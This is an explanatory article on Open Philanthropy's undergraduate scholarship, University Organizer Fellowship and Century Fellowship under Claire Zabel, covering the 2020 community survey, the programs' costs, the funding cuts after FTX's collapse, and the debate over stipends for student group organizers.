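# Open Philanthropy's undergraduate scholarship, University Organizer Fellowship and Century Fellowship under Claire Zabel

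## Why Open Philanthropy paid to recruit students to work on catastrophic risk

Between 2021 and 2025 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy ran three programs that paid students and people early in their careers. It hoped more of them would go on to work on global catastrophic risks, which are dangers such as an engineered pandemic or uncontrolled AI that could kill or permanently harm a large share of humanity. One program was a scholarship for international undergraduates. The University Organizer Fellowship paid people who ran student groups, and the Century Fellowship gave a small number of people at least $100,000 a year for two years.

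Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in 2017. Its main funders were Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff and has given away more than $5 billion, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Open Philanthropy's staff found and recommended grants, while the couple kept ultimate control of the money, according to its chief executive's yearly review (Berger 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*). The organization took its present name, Coefficient Giving, after the last of the three programs closed.

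Claire Zabel led the team behind the programs from 2018 to 2024, so the last handover, in July 2025, came after she left that team. She now heads a different team, which looks for projects that would help most if transformative AI arrives soon, according to her staff page, Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*. Her old team funds community building, which means drawing people into a field and supporting them there. In 2023 it changed its name from "EA Community Growth (Longtermism)" to Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. EA is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, listed the new name among several signs that EA organizations were dropping longtermist arguments and talking about the risks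 directly.

| Program | Opened | Closed or handed over | Successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduate scholarship | 2021, for entry in 2022 | Last deadline March 31, 2024; no awards for entry in 2025 or later | None |
| University Organizer Fellowship | Mid-2022 | EA groups: December 31, 2024. AI safety groups: July 22, 2025 | Centre for Effective Altruism (EA groups); Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship (AI safety groups) |
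| Century Fellowship | Mid-2022 | Applications closed September 14, 2023 | None; Open Philanthropy kept its other early-career grants |

When Open Philanthropy handed the funding of EA group organizers back to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, it noted that the Centre had funded them before 2022. Kairos, a nonprofit that also runs a research mentorship program, took on the AI safety groups (Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*). The programs closed for different reasons, but none was a loss of faith in student groups, and in 2025 Open Philanthropy still called the organizers' work extremely impactful.

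### The 2020 survey

That faith rested in good part on a survey. Between September and November 2020, Eli Rose, a program associate at Open Philanthropy, questioned about 200 people, most of them in or near longtermist work. Zabel managed the project. Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the aim was to learn which community-building efforts had helped bring such people in, and to use the findings to make better grants.

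People could take the survey only by invitation. Rose and Zabel asked well-connected advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and neighboring fields to recommend people who did this work or wanted to, and whose careers looked unusually valuable. The team cared most about what had worked recently, so the advisers' opinion of these people should have risen a good deal since mid-2017. The people also had to know effective altruism, or someone in it, well enough not to find a long personal questionnaire strange. To judge whether a career was valuable enough, advisers were to consider whether they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep the person from being barred from the field. Of 242 people invited, 217 (about 89 percent) answered, and they received $200 for roughly three hours of their time. With a response rate that high, the people who declined can't have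 distorted the results much, but the choice of whom to invite could have.

Rose measured "credit" for a person's path in four ways. In the most detailed, respondents went through a list of 34 organizations, bodies of writing and meeting places connected with effective altruism, and marked how each had affected their positive impact on the world. Under Open Philanthropy's scoring, "slightly helped" earned 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with matching negative scores for hindrance. Respondents could choose "helped a lot" for at most three items. An item's share of credit was its net points divided by the total net points for all items.

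Rose also produced a weighted version, multiplying each respondent's points by a number that advisers had assigned for the expected altruistic value of that person's career. A "helped" from someone with a weight of 50 added 150 points to a student group's total, and a "helped a lot" from someone with a weight of 10 added 100. Most weights were below 100 and a few were far larger, so a handful of respondents could change the weighted results. Rose admitted that ranking people this way "felt weird and risky", and stressed how much guesswork went into the numbers.

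Before seeing the list, respondents had also named, in their own words, the four things in their lives that had most increased their expected impact. In the weighted results, EA groups came first, or tied for first with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, on both measures that used these unprompted answers, but only fourth or seventh on the two that used the list. Rose suspected that a list encourages people to answer the easier question of whether they like an organization, though it may also remind them of things they had forgotten. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves between the two parts. Rose advised giving all four measures about equal weight and, because of these contradictions, treating the results with some suspicion.

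Respondents mentioned 66 groups, including city groups and a few reading groups. Open Philanthropy found that university groups had 64 percent of the groups' points, or 76 percent with weighting. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone had 44 percent, or 53 percent with weighting. Rose took this as a hint that there might be room to do much more at places like Princeton and MIT, but noted that some of the groups there were younger.

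I̶t is a reasonable hint, but another result from the same survey cuts against it.

Open Philanthropy reported that, relative to the size of the student body, MIT undergraduates appeared among the respondents at about twice the rate of Oxford or Cambridge undergraduates. Evidently a university can produce many such people without a student group that gets much of the credit. The numbers are small (7 percent of 217 is about 15 people), and MIT students may be more likely to end up in AI research whatever clubs they join.

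The survey also gave the team a reason to reach people early. Respondents had first heard of EA or related ideas at 20, on average, and thought 16 would have been the best age to hear of them. Many wished they had known before choosing what to study. Rose acknowledged that they might be thinking too highly of their younger selves, but still considered the answers meaningful evidence for reaching people in high school (Open Philanthropy).

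### What 6–7 percent means

When the team launched its two fellowships in 2022, Zabel summed up the case for student groups in one figure. Bergal and Zabel wrote that respondents gave EA groups 6–7 percent of all the credit they gave to EA and EA-adjacent sources, and that about two thirds to three quarters of that went to student groups. Student groups therefore received about 4–5 percent of the total.

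That total covers only organizations, writings and other sources tied to the movement, and excludes parents, temperament and schooling. When Rose let people name any influence, only 45–50 percent of their answers were clearly related to EA or adjacent communities. Combining the two results, student groups account for about 2 percent of what respondents thought had made them useful, though combining them is a stretch because they come from different questions.

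That could still be good value for money, since no item on Rose's list got more than 10 percent of the points and a student group can be cheap to run. But Rose's rankings did not account for cost, and Zabel kept the team's cost-effectiveness estimates private, saying they were rough and partly sensitive. Outsiders can more or less check the credit, but not the value-for-money judgment that justified the spending.

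A more serious problem is that the credit respondents gave an influence is not the same as its counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Rose and Zabel did ask whether something else might have had the same effect, but respondents could only guess, based on memories from years earlier. A proper test would need a comparison group, such as similar students at universities with no EA group, and the survey had none. Quite a few respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Some said that running the group drew them in, but others may have been likely to get involved anyway.

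Rose acknowledged that these were "success stories". A student who came to two meetings, disliked the people and never returned could not appear in the data, so the survey gave little evidence of how many people a weak or pushy group drives away. Most of the recorded effects also dated from 2015 to 2018, before Open Philanthropy's own fellowship existed, and they came disproportionately from four famous universities. Even if every respondent was right about the past, a new group somewhere else, or a better-paid organizer, might not do as much good as the old groups did on average.

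### Recruiting for a cause

Rose and Zabel had mostly picked people with ties to effective altruism (EA) for their survey, so it was almost no use for judging how well other routes into the work might do, which was an important question in 2022. Zabel thought other routes were worth trying. The new fellowship for organizers would fund groups on AI safety, existential risk, forecasting or rationality as well as EA groups.

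In *EA and Longtermism*, a memo she wrote in July 2022, Zabel (2023) wrote that most people in the field had arrived through EA philosophy, had spent years building that path for others, and naturally found it persuasive. She then imagined that they all woke up without their memories and heard the case that AI might soon threaten everyone. She doubted that they would choose EA and longtermism as the best way to recruit help, and thought they would more likely just tell people about the danger.

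In her account, the philosophy was necessary when the risks looked remote, because people needed an unusual reason, such as concern for the far future, to put them first. But once someone believes that a few reckless developers could kill them and their family within decades, she argued, ordinary morality is reason enough. Asking people to take an interest in expected-value reasoning as well only reduces the number who might join. "Not everyone is into that stuff," she wrote. Global health and farm animal welfare had both gained a lot from people with no interest in EA, and she saw no reason why catastrophic risk should be different. She was also concerned about honesty, writing that it felt "a bit dicey" to introduce students to a broad search for the best way to do good while expecting them to end up somewhere fairly specific.

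Zabel herself raised the best counterargument, which was that in 2022 she knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risks who had come to the work through the idea of existential risk alone. This could be because nearly all the recruiting had used EA ideas, but even allowing for that, she found the share who had come through EA surprisingly large. By the time she published the memo in June 2023, she thought that people drawn in by existential risk alone were less scarce and that progress in AI had made her case stronger.

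Readers raised a different worry. Ollie Base asked what would have happened if the movement had fixed its pitch in the early 2010s, when it was about giving to effective charities. The movement might have taken much longer to notice AI. Jelle Donders similarly argued that someone searching for the most important problem will work on AI risk for as long as it deserves it, while someone recruited to AI risk has no particular reason to move on. This seems right, and it is a good argument against closing the EA route. But Zabel proposed only a "medium-sized reallocation" for a few years, and the objection does little to weaken the case for an experiment of that size.

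### When money was plentiful

In 2022 Zabel thought longtermist projects had abundant funding but few people motivated to carry them out. If transformative AI was close, the money also had to be spent soon to do any good. She concluded that cost-effectiveness "isn't always the most useful framing", although her team still estimated it for large or common uses of funds. On that view, it made sense to spend freely on anything that might increase the number of capable people, including stipends to pay organizers for their time.

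The view was reasonable when she wrote it, but the facts changed within months. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half over 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped, and had recovered only half of the loss by March 2024. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid fraud, which ended the Future Fund, a big new source of grants for work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had expected that fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Berger wrote that losing it cut the money Open Philanthropy expected for the field by more than half.

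Open Philanthropy paused new commitments on catastrophic risks until early 2023 and raised its funding bar, the minimum expected value per dollar that a grant must reach. Some earlier grants no longer looked good, and Berger gave the example of the purchase of Wytham Abbey, an event space near Oxford. Open Philanthropy had agreed to fund it when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful. For the scholarship's 2023/24 round, Open Philanthropy warned that the bar had "risen significantly" and that it might make no American awards.

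Berger still planned to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the following few years, if enough grants cleared the higher bar. Staff had also become a bottleneck. Grants in this area had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the number of program staff only doubled, which made small grants to students harder to justify because each needed someone's attention. Money may since have become more plentiful again. *Senior Advisor, GCR Partnerships*, a job advertisement published after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, describes the next few years as a unique chance to expand philanthropic funding for AI safety and biosecurity, with a new generation of major donors.

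## The undergraduate scholarship for international students

The scholarship was the oldest of the three programs, and it reached people at the youngest age, before they had started university. Open Philanthropy announced it in 2021, while money was still plentiful. Open Philanthropy had tried something similar on a small scale in 2019, when it recommended about $49,676 for the tuition, living costs and travel of students whose studies or interests related to effective altruism, according to its *EA Scholarships*. Zabel investigated those grants with her colleague Bastian Stern, who later helped run the undergraduate scholarship.

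The new program required no tie to effective altruism. Applicants needed "exceptional academic merit" and an interest in using their careers to do as much good as possible. Coefficient Giving's *Undergraduate Scholarships* lists no other funding criteria, and that description does not mention AI, pandemics or catastrophic risk.

Open Philanthropy budgeted the scholarships as part of its work to increase the number of people reducing global catastrophic risks, and the team hoped the students would later join that effort. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Undergraduate Scholarships (2022)* uses the older wording, about people working "to improve the long-run future". The published terms required admission to an approved university but did not require students to choose a particular subject or career. Zabel's concern about being honest with students seems to apply to the scholarships at least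 as much as to student groups.

### Who could apply, and where

For entry in 2022, the American list included Caltech, Stanford, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Columbia, Brown and Berkeley, and the British list included Oxford, Cambridge and Imperial College London. Duke was on the American list by the third round, for entry in 2024. Only students who did not count as domestic for admissions and financial aid could apply, which in Britain meant those without "Home" fee status. These students could get far fewer scholarships than domestic students, and in Britain they also paid higher fees.

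Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Yale were not on the list because they already admit international students without considering whether the family can pay (need-blind admission) and then cover the full amount that it can't. A scholarship to Harvard would therefore mostly have saved Harvard money. Most of the American universities on the list were need-sensitive for international applicants, so asking for aid could hurt a student's chances of admission. By the third round, Open Philanthropy had added Amherst, Dartmouth and Bowdoin to the universities where it generally wouldn't fund students. It allowed exceptions only for candidates who had also been admitted to a university on the main list.

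This rule was sensible, but it also shows how narrow a gap the scholarship could fill. The strongest applicants had the best chance of getting into Harvard or MIT, which would have paid for them anyway. Stern pointed out that people with such good records also had some chance of getting money from the listed universities. The scholarship made the most difference to students who were good enough for Stanford or Chicago, had no offer from a need-blind university, and could not have paid without help. Open Philanthropy could not know in August or October which applicants these would be.

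In 2023, a reader asked how staff had drawn up the list. Staff replied that they had made their own ranking of American universities, considering selectivity, students' academic strength, and which of two universities students tended to choose when admitted to both. They then checked the result against existing rankings and the impressions of people who knew American admissions well. For Britain, they mainly used national rankings, along with anecdotal evidence that Imperial was the next best choice after Oxford and Cambridge for many science and engineering students.

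### Paying before the university decides

Applicants submitted academic records, information about their family's finances, and three essays of up to 1,500 characters (about 250 words) each. Open Philanthropy advised them to spend no more than two or three hours writing the essays. In the third round, finalists also had an interview and sometimes further assignments. The team did not fix the number of awards, because it intended to fund everyone above a certain standard.

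Applicants could only partly tell what that standard was. Stern said that the odds should be good for someone whose grades matched those of students the universities usually admitted, and who came across as "unusually thoughtful" about how to do good. Stern conceded that the second part was unhelpfully vague. It is hard to see how Stern could have made it precise, but the vagueness meant that the program relied heavily on judging teenagers' motives from 750 words and, later, an interview.

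Open Philanthropy timed its decisions so that most students could mention the scholarship in their university applications, which may improve the chance of admission at a need-sensitive university. In the first round, students applying early to an American university had to apply to Open Philanthropy by October 1, 2021, and could expect an answer by mid to late October, shortly before the universities' early deadlines around November 1. Everyone else applying to American universities had until November 12 and would hear by mid-December, before most regular deadlines in early January. Berkeley was an exception because its deadline was November 30, so a student who used the later date would have heard too late to include the award in the application.

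Unlike others, students seeking places only at British universities applied to Open Philanthropy after they had a university offer. Their deadline was March 31, and they expected to hear back by mid-April.

A reader of the 2021 announcement pointed out that students applying to American universities had to book admissions tests, collect references and write essays well before they knew whether they would get funding, and that some might not bother. Stern agreed that opening earlier would help, but said the program had launched too late in the year to do so. The main deadline was August 15, 2022 for the second round and August 18, 2023 for the third, with answers promised by early September. Because later applicants might do better with a few more months to polish their essays, staff planned to allow for this when comparing them with early applicants.

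The earlier start probably also made it easier to address complaints about the form's financial questions. One reader estimated that gathering the details could take one to three hours, and another noted that some parents would not want to tell their children what they earned. Stern replied that the form was already less detailed than the standard American aid forms, and that asking for the figures at a second stage would have slowed decisions and forced earlier deadlines. By the third round the deadlines were earlier, and Coefficient Giving says the form asked only for basic financial information, with more requested from candidates who advanced.

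By then the program also paid an outside provider to give one-on-one admissions counseling to scholarship winners applying to American universities. Those who applied after the program's main deadline might get a more limited version. Winners applying to British universities got a presentation on how admissions there worked. Staff thought students benefited a good deal from starting with a counselor early, especially if they were applying through an early round. Students could use the scholarship only if a listed university admitted them, so counseling, which cost much less than the scholarship, could determine whether they used it.

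### What a scholar cost

Open Philanthropy offered scholarships to seven people in the second round, in 2022/23. Five were applying to American universities, some of them to British ones as well, and two were applying only to British ones. Fewer than seven may have taken up a place. For the first round, there is only Stern's guess, made while applications were open, that Open Philanthropy would make "a handful" of awards.

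The cost per person is hard to calculate from the published totals. Open Philanthropy lists its June 2022 award as about $2,231,208, while Good Ventures lists it as $2,249,468. Both organizations date their latest update to August 2024, and both call the amount an estimate because future tuition and exchange rates were uncertain. Open Philanthropy also published a figure of $2,392,682, updated in March 2024, for scholarships it described in nearly the same words. This may be an earlier estimate of the June 2022 award or the amount for another round, so adding it to the first figure could count the same students twice.

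The June 2022 total can't be divided by seven to get an amount per offer, because the seven offers came later. The award was made after the first round's decisions and before the second round's main deadline, so it must originally have been for the first round. Whether the current total covers only that round is uncertain. An earlier listing gave the award as $1,469,137, and ordinary tuition rises would not explain why it grew by half in two years. Perhaps Open Philanthropy charged later scholars to the same award, or some students needed more than it had expected.

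The price of the degrees is a better guide to what each scholarship cost. A reader in 2021 put the cost of a year at Brown at $76,000, which comes to about $300,000 over four years. A full scholarship to an American university probably cost about that much, and a partial one less. Scholarships to British universities would usually have cost less too, since many British degrees take three years.

A $300,000 scholarship has to make a large difference to justify its cost. If it raised a student's chance of later doing valuable work on catastrophic risks by ten percentage points, each additional person doing that work would have cost about $3 million. The ten-point figure is invented, and perhaps generous for an 18-year-old with no commitment to the field. The cost could be defensible if a few of these people turned out to be exceptional, and some advisers in the team's 2020 survey valued some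 careers far above others. A better university might also improve the work of someone who would have entered the field anyway. But the case for the scholarship depends on rare, very large successes, and with perhaps half a dozen awards a year, the program could easily have had none.

### Zurich, Africa and cheaper help

Readers mostly objected to the scholarship's cost. In 2021, one asked why it covered only universities in the United States and Britain, and gave the example of ETH Zurich, a highly ranked Swiss university with tuition of about $1,200 a year. The reader thought one student's tuition at Brown could pay for up to four students to live and study in Zurich, even though the city is expensive.

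Stern answered that most of the very best universities were in the two countries, and that studying there opened up careers in the English-speaking world. ETH was the only university outside them that two well-known world rankings both placed in the top 20, though Stern told readers to take such rankings with "a major pinch of salt". Stern said including ETH might have been reasonable, but it seemed to teach undergraduates in German, which ruled it out for the vast majority of likely applicants.

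The point about German answers the ETH example fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the wider objection. Another reader put that objection as a preference for more bets, since the same money might send five students to a good university or one to a great one. To answer that, Open Philanthropy would have needed some idea of how much a great university adds to the later work of a student who could already get into it. The 2020 survey could not separate the effect of attending a famous university from the kind of students those universities admitted.

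In 2023 a reader took the comparison further, writing that four years at Harvard cost more than $300,000 and that the same sum could put 50 students through top universities in Africa. The scholarship generally did not pay for Harvard, but the sum is about right for the American universities it did pay for. The reader gave no source for the African figure, which works out at $1,500 per student per year. Nobody from Open Philanthropy replied under the announcement.

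If the aim was to educate people, the objection looks decisive to me even if the African figure is several times too low.

 

If the aim was to find a handful of people who might do unusually important work on catastrophic risks, the number of degrees per dollar matters much less than whether such people were easier to find, or became more useful, at Stanford than at a university in Nairobi or Cape Town. Betting that they were is defensible, but Open Philanthropy did not publish evidence for it. The program was also advertised simply as support for altruistic students, which made it natural to compare degrees per dollar.

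Paying for help with applications instead of degrees was the suggestion that best fitted the program's aims. In 2023 a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would encourage students to apply to Harvard, MIT and other universities with generous aid, since getting someone into one would be far cheaper than paying tuition elsewhere. Another reader thought that spending a few thousand dollars to get international students into very good universities with aid would do more per dollar than paying four years of fees at a top one. Staff replied that they left the choice of university to the scholars, who generally knew that applying to Harvard or MIT was a good idea. Staff were also open to paying for counseling for some applicants who narrowly missed a scholarship.

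That reply is a partial concession. If counseling cost $5,000 per student, for example, 60 students could have it for the price of one full American scholarship. Counting only degrees, it would match the scholarship if it got just one or two of them into a university that paid their way. But few American universities offer international students much aid, and their places are limited, so a counseled student may take a place from another applicant who needed it just as much. Open Philanthropy would gain from this only if its own candidates were more likely to do important work.

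A reader had also proposed a version of this in 2021, a program for developing countries with a one-page application and a short test, followed by help with university and funding applications for those who passed. Stern found the idea promising and said other people had shown interest in it, but doubted it suited Open Philanthropy, which usually made larger grants. Stern also thought someone should gather the practical information for international applicants in one place, including realistic odds of admission, because the existing guides often weren't very good.

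### A higher bar, then closure

The third round opened in 2023, after Open Philanthropy had raised its funding bar, which greatly reduced the number of scholarships it expected to offer. According to Coefficient Giving, the forecast at the time was zero to two offers for American universities and two to four for British ones, possibly with some overlap, compared with seven offers the year before. Staff did not explain why they expected British offers to fall less, but the reason is probably their lower cost. The final number of offers is not public.

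The program then closed for good, and Coefficient Giving did not give a reason in its notice. The most likely reason is the higher bar, which had already sharply reduced the expected number of awards. Even with perhaps three or four scholars a year, the program needed people to read applications, hold interviews and check family finances when staff were scarce. Timing may also have contributed, because a student who started an American degree in 2024 would normally finish in 2028, and the team's leader thought that transformative AI might be close.

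Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures appears to have published anything about how the scholars fared. Career outcomes are missing partly because students who entered American universities in 2022 would normally not graduate until 2026. But Open Philanthropy could have reported much sooner how many scholars won a university place, what they chose to study, and how many would have gone to the same university without the money. The last figure would have been the most useful, and the team could have helped estimate it by asking unsuccessful finalists where they ended up.

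## The University Organizer Fellowship and the dispute over paying students

The University Organizer Fellowship cost much less per person than the scholarship. Between 2022 and April 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.87 million for the fellows, who ran groups in more than 100 places, from Harvard and Oxford to Hanoi and Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. This was a little over $50,000 per place across roughly two years, or about a sixth of the price of one full American degree. Critics objected that some of the money paid undergraduates to run a club, but said little about the total.

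### What Open Philanthropy took over

In 2022, Zabel's team took over the Centre for Effective Altruism's role of funding organizers and opened applications to organizers at almost any college or university in the world. Their groups no longer had to be about effective altruism, though EA groups focused mostly on present-day problems such as global poverty were still welcome. Bergal and Zabel wrote that they would not offer mentoring or retreats, at least at first, and would refer groups to the Centre and others for that support.

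Within weeks, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the movement, stopped accepting applications from university groups that could apply to the new fellowship. The fund was short of staff and thought a funder with more time for strategy should make these decisions. It put Open Philanthropy's acceptance rate at about 68 percent, compared with just under 85 percent for its own university grants. It thought the stricter standard was probably right, but admitted that this view was partly deference. It also acknowledged a drawback, which is that if one organization makes most of the decisions, its mistakes are all in the same direction.

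### Bergal's criteria

Asya Bergal, who worked on Zabel's team, wrote that she looked for organizers who were truth-seeking and open-minded, who understood their group's subject or at least knew the limits of their understanding, who had enough social skill not to put others off, and who cared about the group. She added the last criterion after a reader complained that her original list could describe friendly, hardworking philosophers who behaved no better than anyone else.

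She put ambition only on her second list, of qualities that were nice to have. She worried more about an ambitious organizer with a weak grasp of the ideas than about an unambitious one, because the ambitious one could misrepresent the ideas to many more students and drive away the promising ones. When a reader asked whether she would rather see more ambition or more truth-seeking, she chose truth-seeking and said it wasn't close, since EA groups had already had a big push toward ambition. She did wish the organizers of local rationality groups were more ambitious. She also thought it was better for groups to have a small core of members who had good discussions than to keep trying to attract more people.

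Bergal relaxed the first two criteria in some cases, for example if an organizer only handled logistics or had stronger colleagues who wanted them in the group. She also relaxed them for groups far from any EA hub, where few people had encountered the ideas and a better organizer was unlikely to appear soon. By August 2022 the team had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly, or 60 percent.

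The application form asked about applicants' backgrounds, planned hours and role, and references were optional. Those who passed a first screen might have to answer questions on video or do an interview, and Open Philanthropy aimed to finish the process within six weeks. The fellowship did not require experience and did not pay for work already done.

Bergal urged people to apply even if they would have done the same work for free. She thought money generally led to better work, and that it showed other students that organizing was valued and didn't require big sacrifices. Funding people who would have volunteered anyway makes the program's counterfactual effect harder to defend, because the funder pays for all of their work but gets only the improvement in it.

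### How the pay changed

Open Philanthropy first advertised stipends as full-time annual rates, prorated for part-time work. The rate for American undergraduates was $45,000 to $80,000 a year. Bergal said the fellowship was meant for people working much less than full-time, and most grants were for 15 hours a week or less. Open Philanthropy later switched to hourly rates. The table converts the early rates to hourly pay by assuming a 2,000-hour working year, a common American convention.

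| Part-time organizers | Early scale, per hour (converted) | Later scale, per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US undergraduates | $22.50–40 | $21–27 |
| US non-undergraduates | $30–47.50 | $25–32 |
| UK undergraduates | £15.90–23.90 | £15–19 |
| UK non-undergraduates | £17.90–27.95 | £18–23 |

The bottom of the undergraduate pay scale barely changed, while the top fell by about a third in the United States. Under the later scale, an American undergraduate who worked 15 hours a week for 30 weeks would have received roughly $9,500 to $12,000 a year. Fellows were not employees and usually received the money as a lump sum. They could spend up to a tenth of their paid time learning about their group's subject, for instance by reading machine learning papers.

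Starting pay for full-time organizers in the United States was $5,500 to $7,000 a month, with up to 25 percent more if the work needed technical expertise. Group expenses were separate and were commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year.

### Would $35 an hour buy a better group than $20?

Zabel supported paying organizers well because it could make their groups stronger. She was "pretty confident" that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money if it made the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of middling. A middling group, she reasoned, might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one.

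If an organizer works 450 hours a year (15 hours a week for 30 weeks), the raise costs $6,750 by her numbers. If each raise increases the chance of a very strong group by five percentage points, Open Philanthropy would have to give 20 raises, at a cost of $135,000, to get one additional very strong group for a year, on average.

By the $150,000 benchmark that advisers applied to careers in the team's 2020 survey, the raise pays for itself if a very strong group produces one more such person a year than a middling group would. That seems quite possible at a good university. But Open Philanthropy was willing to fund any number of organizers per group, and three working these hours would bring the cost to $405,000. If the raise adds only one percentage point, the cost is $675,000 even with a single organizer, and the group would need to produce four or five more such people a year.

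So the case for higher pay depends almost entirely on the five points, and Zabel had little evidence for them. She noted that some groups had done far better than others, even among top universities, and concluded that moderate differences between organizers mattered a great deal. That may be right, but a lucky intake of students or an interested professor could produce the same pattern. Even if organizers do matter, an extra $15 an hour may not attract better ones. Zabel called the higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years. Open Philanthropy appears never to have published a test of it, and its later undergraduate pay scale had a maximum of $27 an hour.

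Her calculation also left out the risks of paying, which she discussed separately. Generous stipends might attract people who cared mainly about the money. She had no objection to that in principle ("we're funding work, not feelings"), but an organizer's results are hard to measure, and people who share a funder's goals are less likely to leave for a better offer or quietly turn the group to another purpose. She weighed this against anecdotes of promising people whom low pay had put off, some of whom had gone on to do things she thought less valuable. She hoped that a larger staff would catch most of the people who were only pretending to share the funder's goals.

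She accepted that the payments might look frivolous, but preferred to explain an unusual decision rather than avoid it for fear of disapproval. She expected the problem to be milder for AI safety groups, because people associate AI with well-paid technology jobs and because these groups don't implicitly claim to be the best use of money.

Her last worry was that her team would give organizers too little support. It had assigned fewer people to groups than the Centre had, and she admitted she had no great response, though she was confident that the team would catch up or empower others who could. This proved the most accurate of her predictions, since Open Philanthropy gave much the same reason when it handed the groups over.

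### Critics on campus

The argument about money had started before the fellowship opened. Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, thought most of the movement's new spending was worthwhile, but reported having to defend the spending more often than the movement's ideas. Some of the objectors were committed group members. Rosenfeld also described a first-year student who learns that starting a longtermist group brings pay, flights to conferences and almost any resources the group could use, and questioned how hard that student would look for flaws in longtermism. Several organizers had told Rosenfeld that they weren't convinced of longtermism but pursued it anyway because of the money.

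This is a more serious problem for the fellowship than bad publicity because it concerns truth-seeking, the quality Bergal put first. If pay makes it harder for people to change their minds, a funder can select them for truth-seeking and then make them less truth-seeking.

*University EA Groups Need Fixing* (Banerjee 2023) is a first-hand account by a paid organizer, written after stepping down as president of Columbia's EA group and leaving the movement. At the end of one introductory course, Banerjee asked the participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, although neither had any background in AI. Banerjee took this as a sign of shaky reasoning, but put time into getting those two to conferences and workshops and did not follow up with the others. Bergal's criteria should have prevented this, and Columbia was among the universities where Open Philanthropy funded organizers.

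Banerjee had received "an outrageous amount of money" for the role but did not take it more seriously as a result. Banerjee argued that other students ran their clubs for free, that most EA organizers came from wealthy families, and that the campus newspaper would surely have attacked the group if it had known about the pay. Banerjee proposed paying only those in financial need. Otherwise, Open Philanthropy should use its own exit survey to decide, cutting the rate to about $15 an hour if the money had helped somewhat and ending the payments if it had not.

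Another organizer described the opposite experience in a reply. Before the stipend, they had felt guilty that running the group distracted them from more important things. Afterwards they at least doubled their hours and felt responsible for doing the job well. The organizer also disputed that paid clubs were strange, since several of the more serious clubs on campus, including environmental and Christian groups, paid students or interns. Two anecdotes can't settle the matter, and both writers said they wanted to see the survey.

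### Open Philanthropy stops paying undergraduates

The findings came out in December 2024 as a summary without figures. Open Philanthropy had surveyed organizers it funded and found that stipends had, on average, increased their motivation, hours and self-assessed effectiveness. Some would not have organized at all without the money. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, called the effect substantive but not enormous. Organizers also reported that other students frequently took a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning the stipends for fear of how it would look.

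Both findings come from the people who received the money. They had some reason to say it helped, so their reports of disapproval are more convincing than their reports of benefit. But they could only report the reactions they noticed, and a student who heard about the pay and never came back would not have told them why.

Rose announced that Open Philanthropy would accept no new applications for undergraduate stipends after December 31, 2024, whatever the group's subject, and called the decision "tough and non-obvious". Organizers already had to discuss unusual ideas with other students, and Rose, citing Rosenfeld, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, thought it would be better if they didn't also have to defend their pay. Food, retreats and other group expenses still seemed to Rose worth the awkwardness. Graduate students running groups outside effective altruism kept their stipends,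 because paying them is more common and their time is generally worth more. Rose had overlooked them in the original announcement and corrected it in January.

In the same announcement, Rose returned all funding of EA groups to the Centre. Open Philanthropy wanted to move small-grants programs elsewhere when it could, and funding university groups well took a lot of energy. The Centre already mentored organizers and held retreats for them, so it knew far more about what was happening in the groups. Rose judged that Open Philanthropy had been an okay home for the program but could not have been an excellent one.

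Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, objected to the stipend decision within two hours. According to another commenter, Lightcone had apparently lost Good Ventures' support. Habryka argued that if stipends were cost-effective, dropping them to look frugal was itself wasteful, because doing the same good another way would cost more. He also argued that organizers would find the reversal harder to explain than the stipends, since their clubs taught people to follow cost-effectiveness even to odd conclusions and their funder had backed down because people found the stipends odd.

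Zach Stein-Perlman called this circular. Open Philanthropy evidently believed that ending the stipends would do more good than keeping them, given the effect on students' impressions, so it had compromised no principle. It might have misjudged the effect, but that would be an ordinary mistake.

Stein-Perlman has the better argument. If a stipend drives away some of the students the group exists to attract, that makes it less cost-effective. Habryka's reply was stronger than the original objection. He argued that the students whose reaction worried Open Philanthropy were the same people the club hoped to teach about cost-effectiveness, and that it seemed a bad start to assume they wouldn't understand. In practice, though, hardly any new member will ask why a student club's president is unpaid.

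Another commenter, David T, questioned whether the stipends had been cost-effective. Paid organizers may well do more than volunteers, but not enough more to justify the cost, and Rose had described only a moderate gain. Habryka answered that Open Philanthropy staff used to rate university groups well above most of their other grants. That may be true, but those ratings covered the groups as a whole, and David T's question depended on how much the pay added.

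A commenter called Jason made the most practical suggestion, which was to keep stipends for students in financial need and cap them at the usual campus wage. Jobs in the field are competitive and many applicants have run a group, so unpaid organizing favors students whose families can support them. A funder could judge need roughly by whether a student received need-based aid or had given up a paid campus job to organize. A staff member at the Centre had told Banerjee in 2023 that need was hard to track. Jason's tests would be imperfect too, but they are easy to apply, and a stipend at the campus rate resembles any other student job. Rose did not explain why Open Philanthropy passed over this option.

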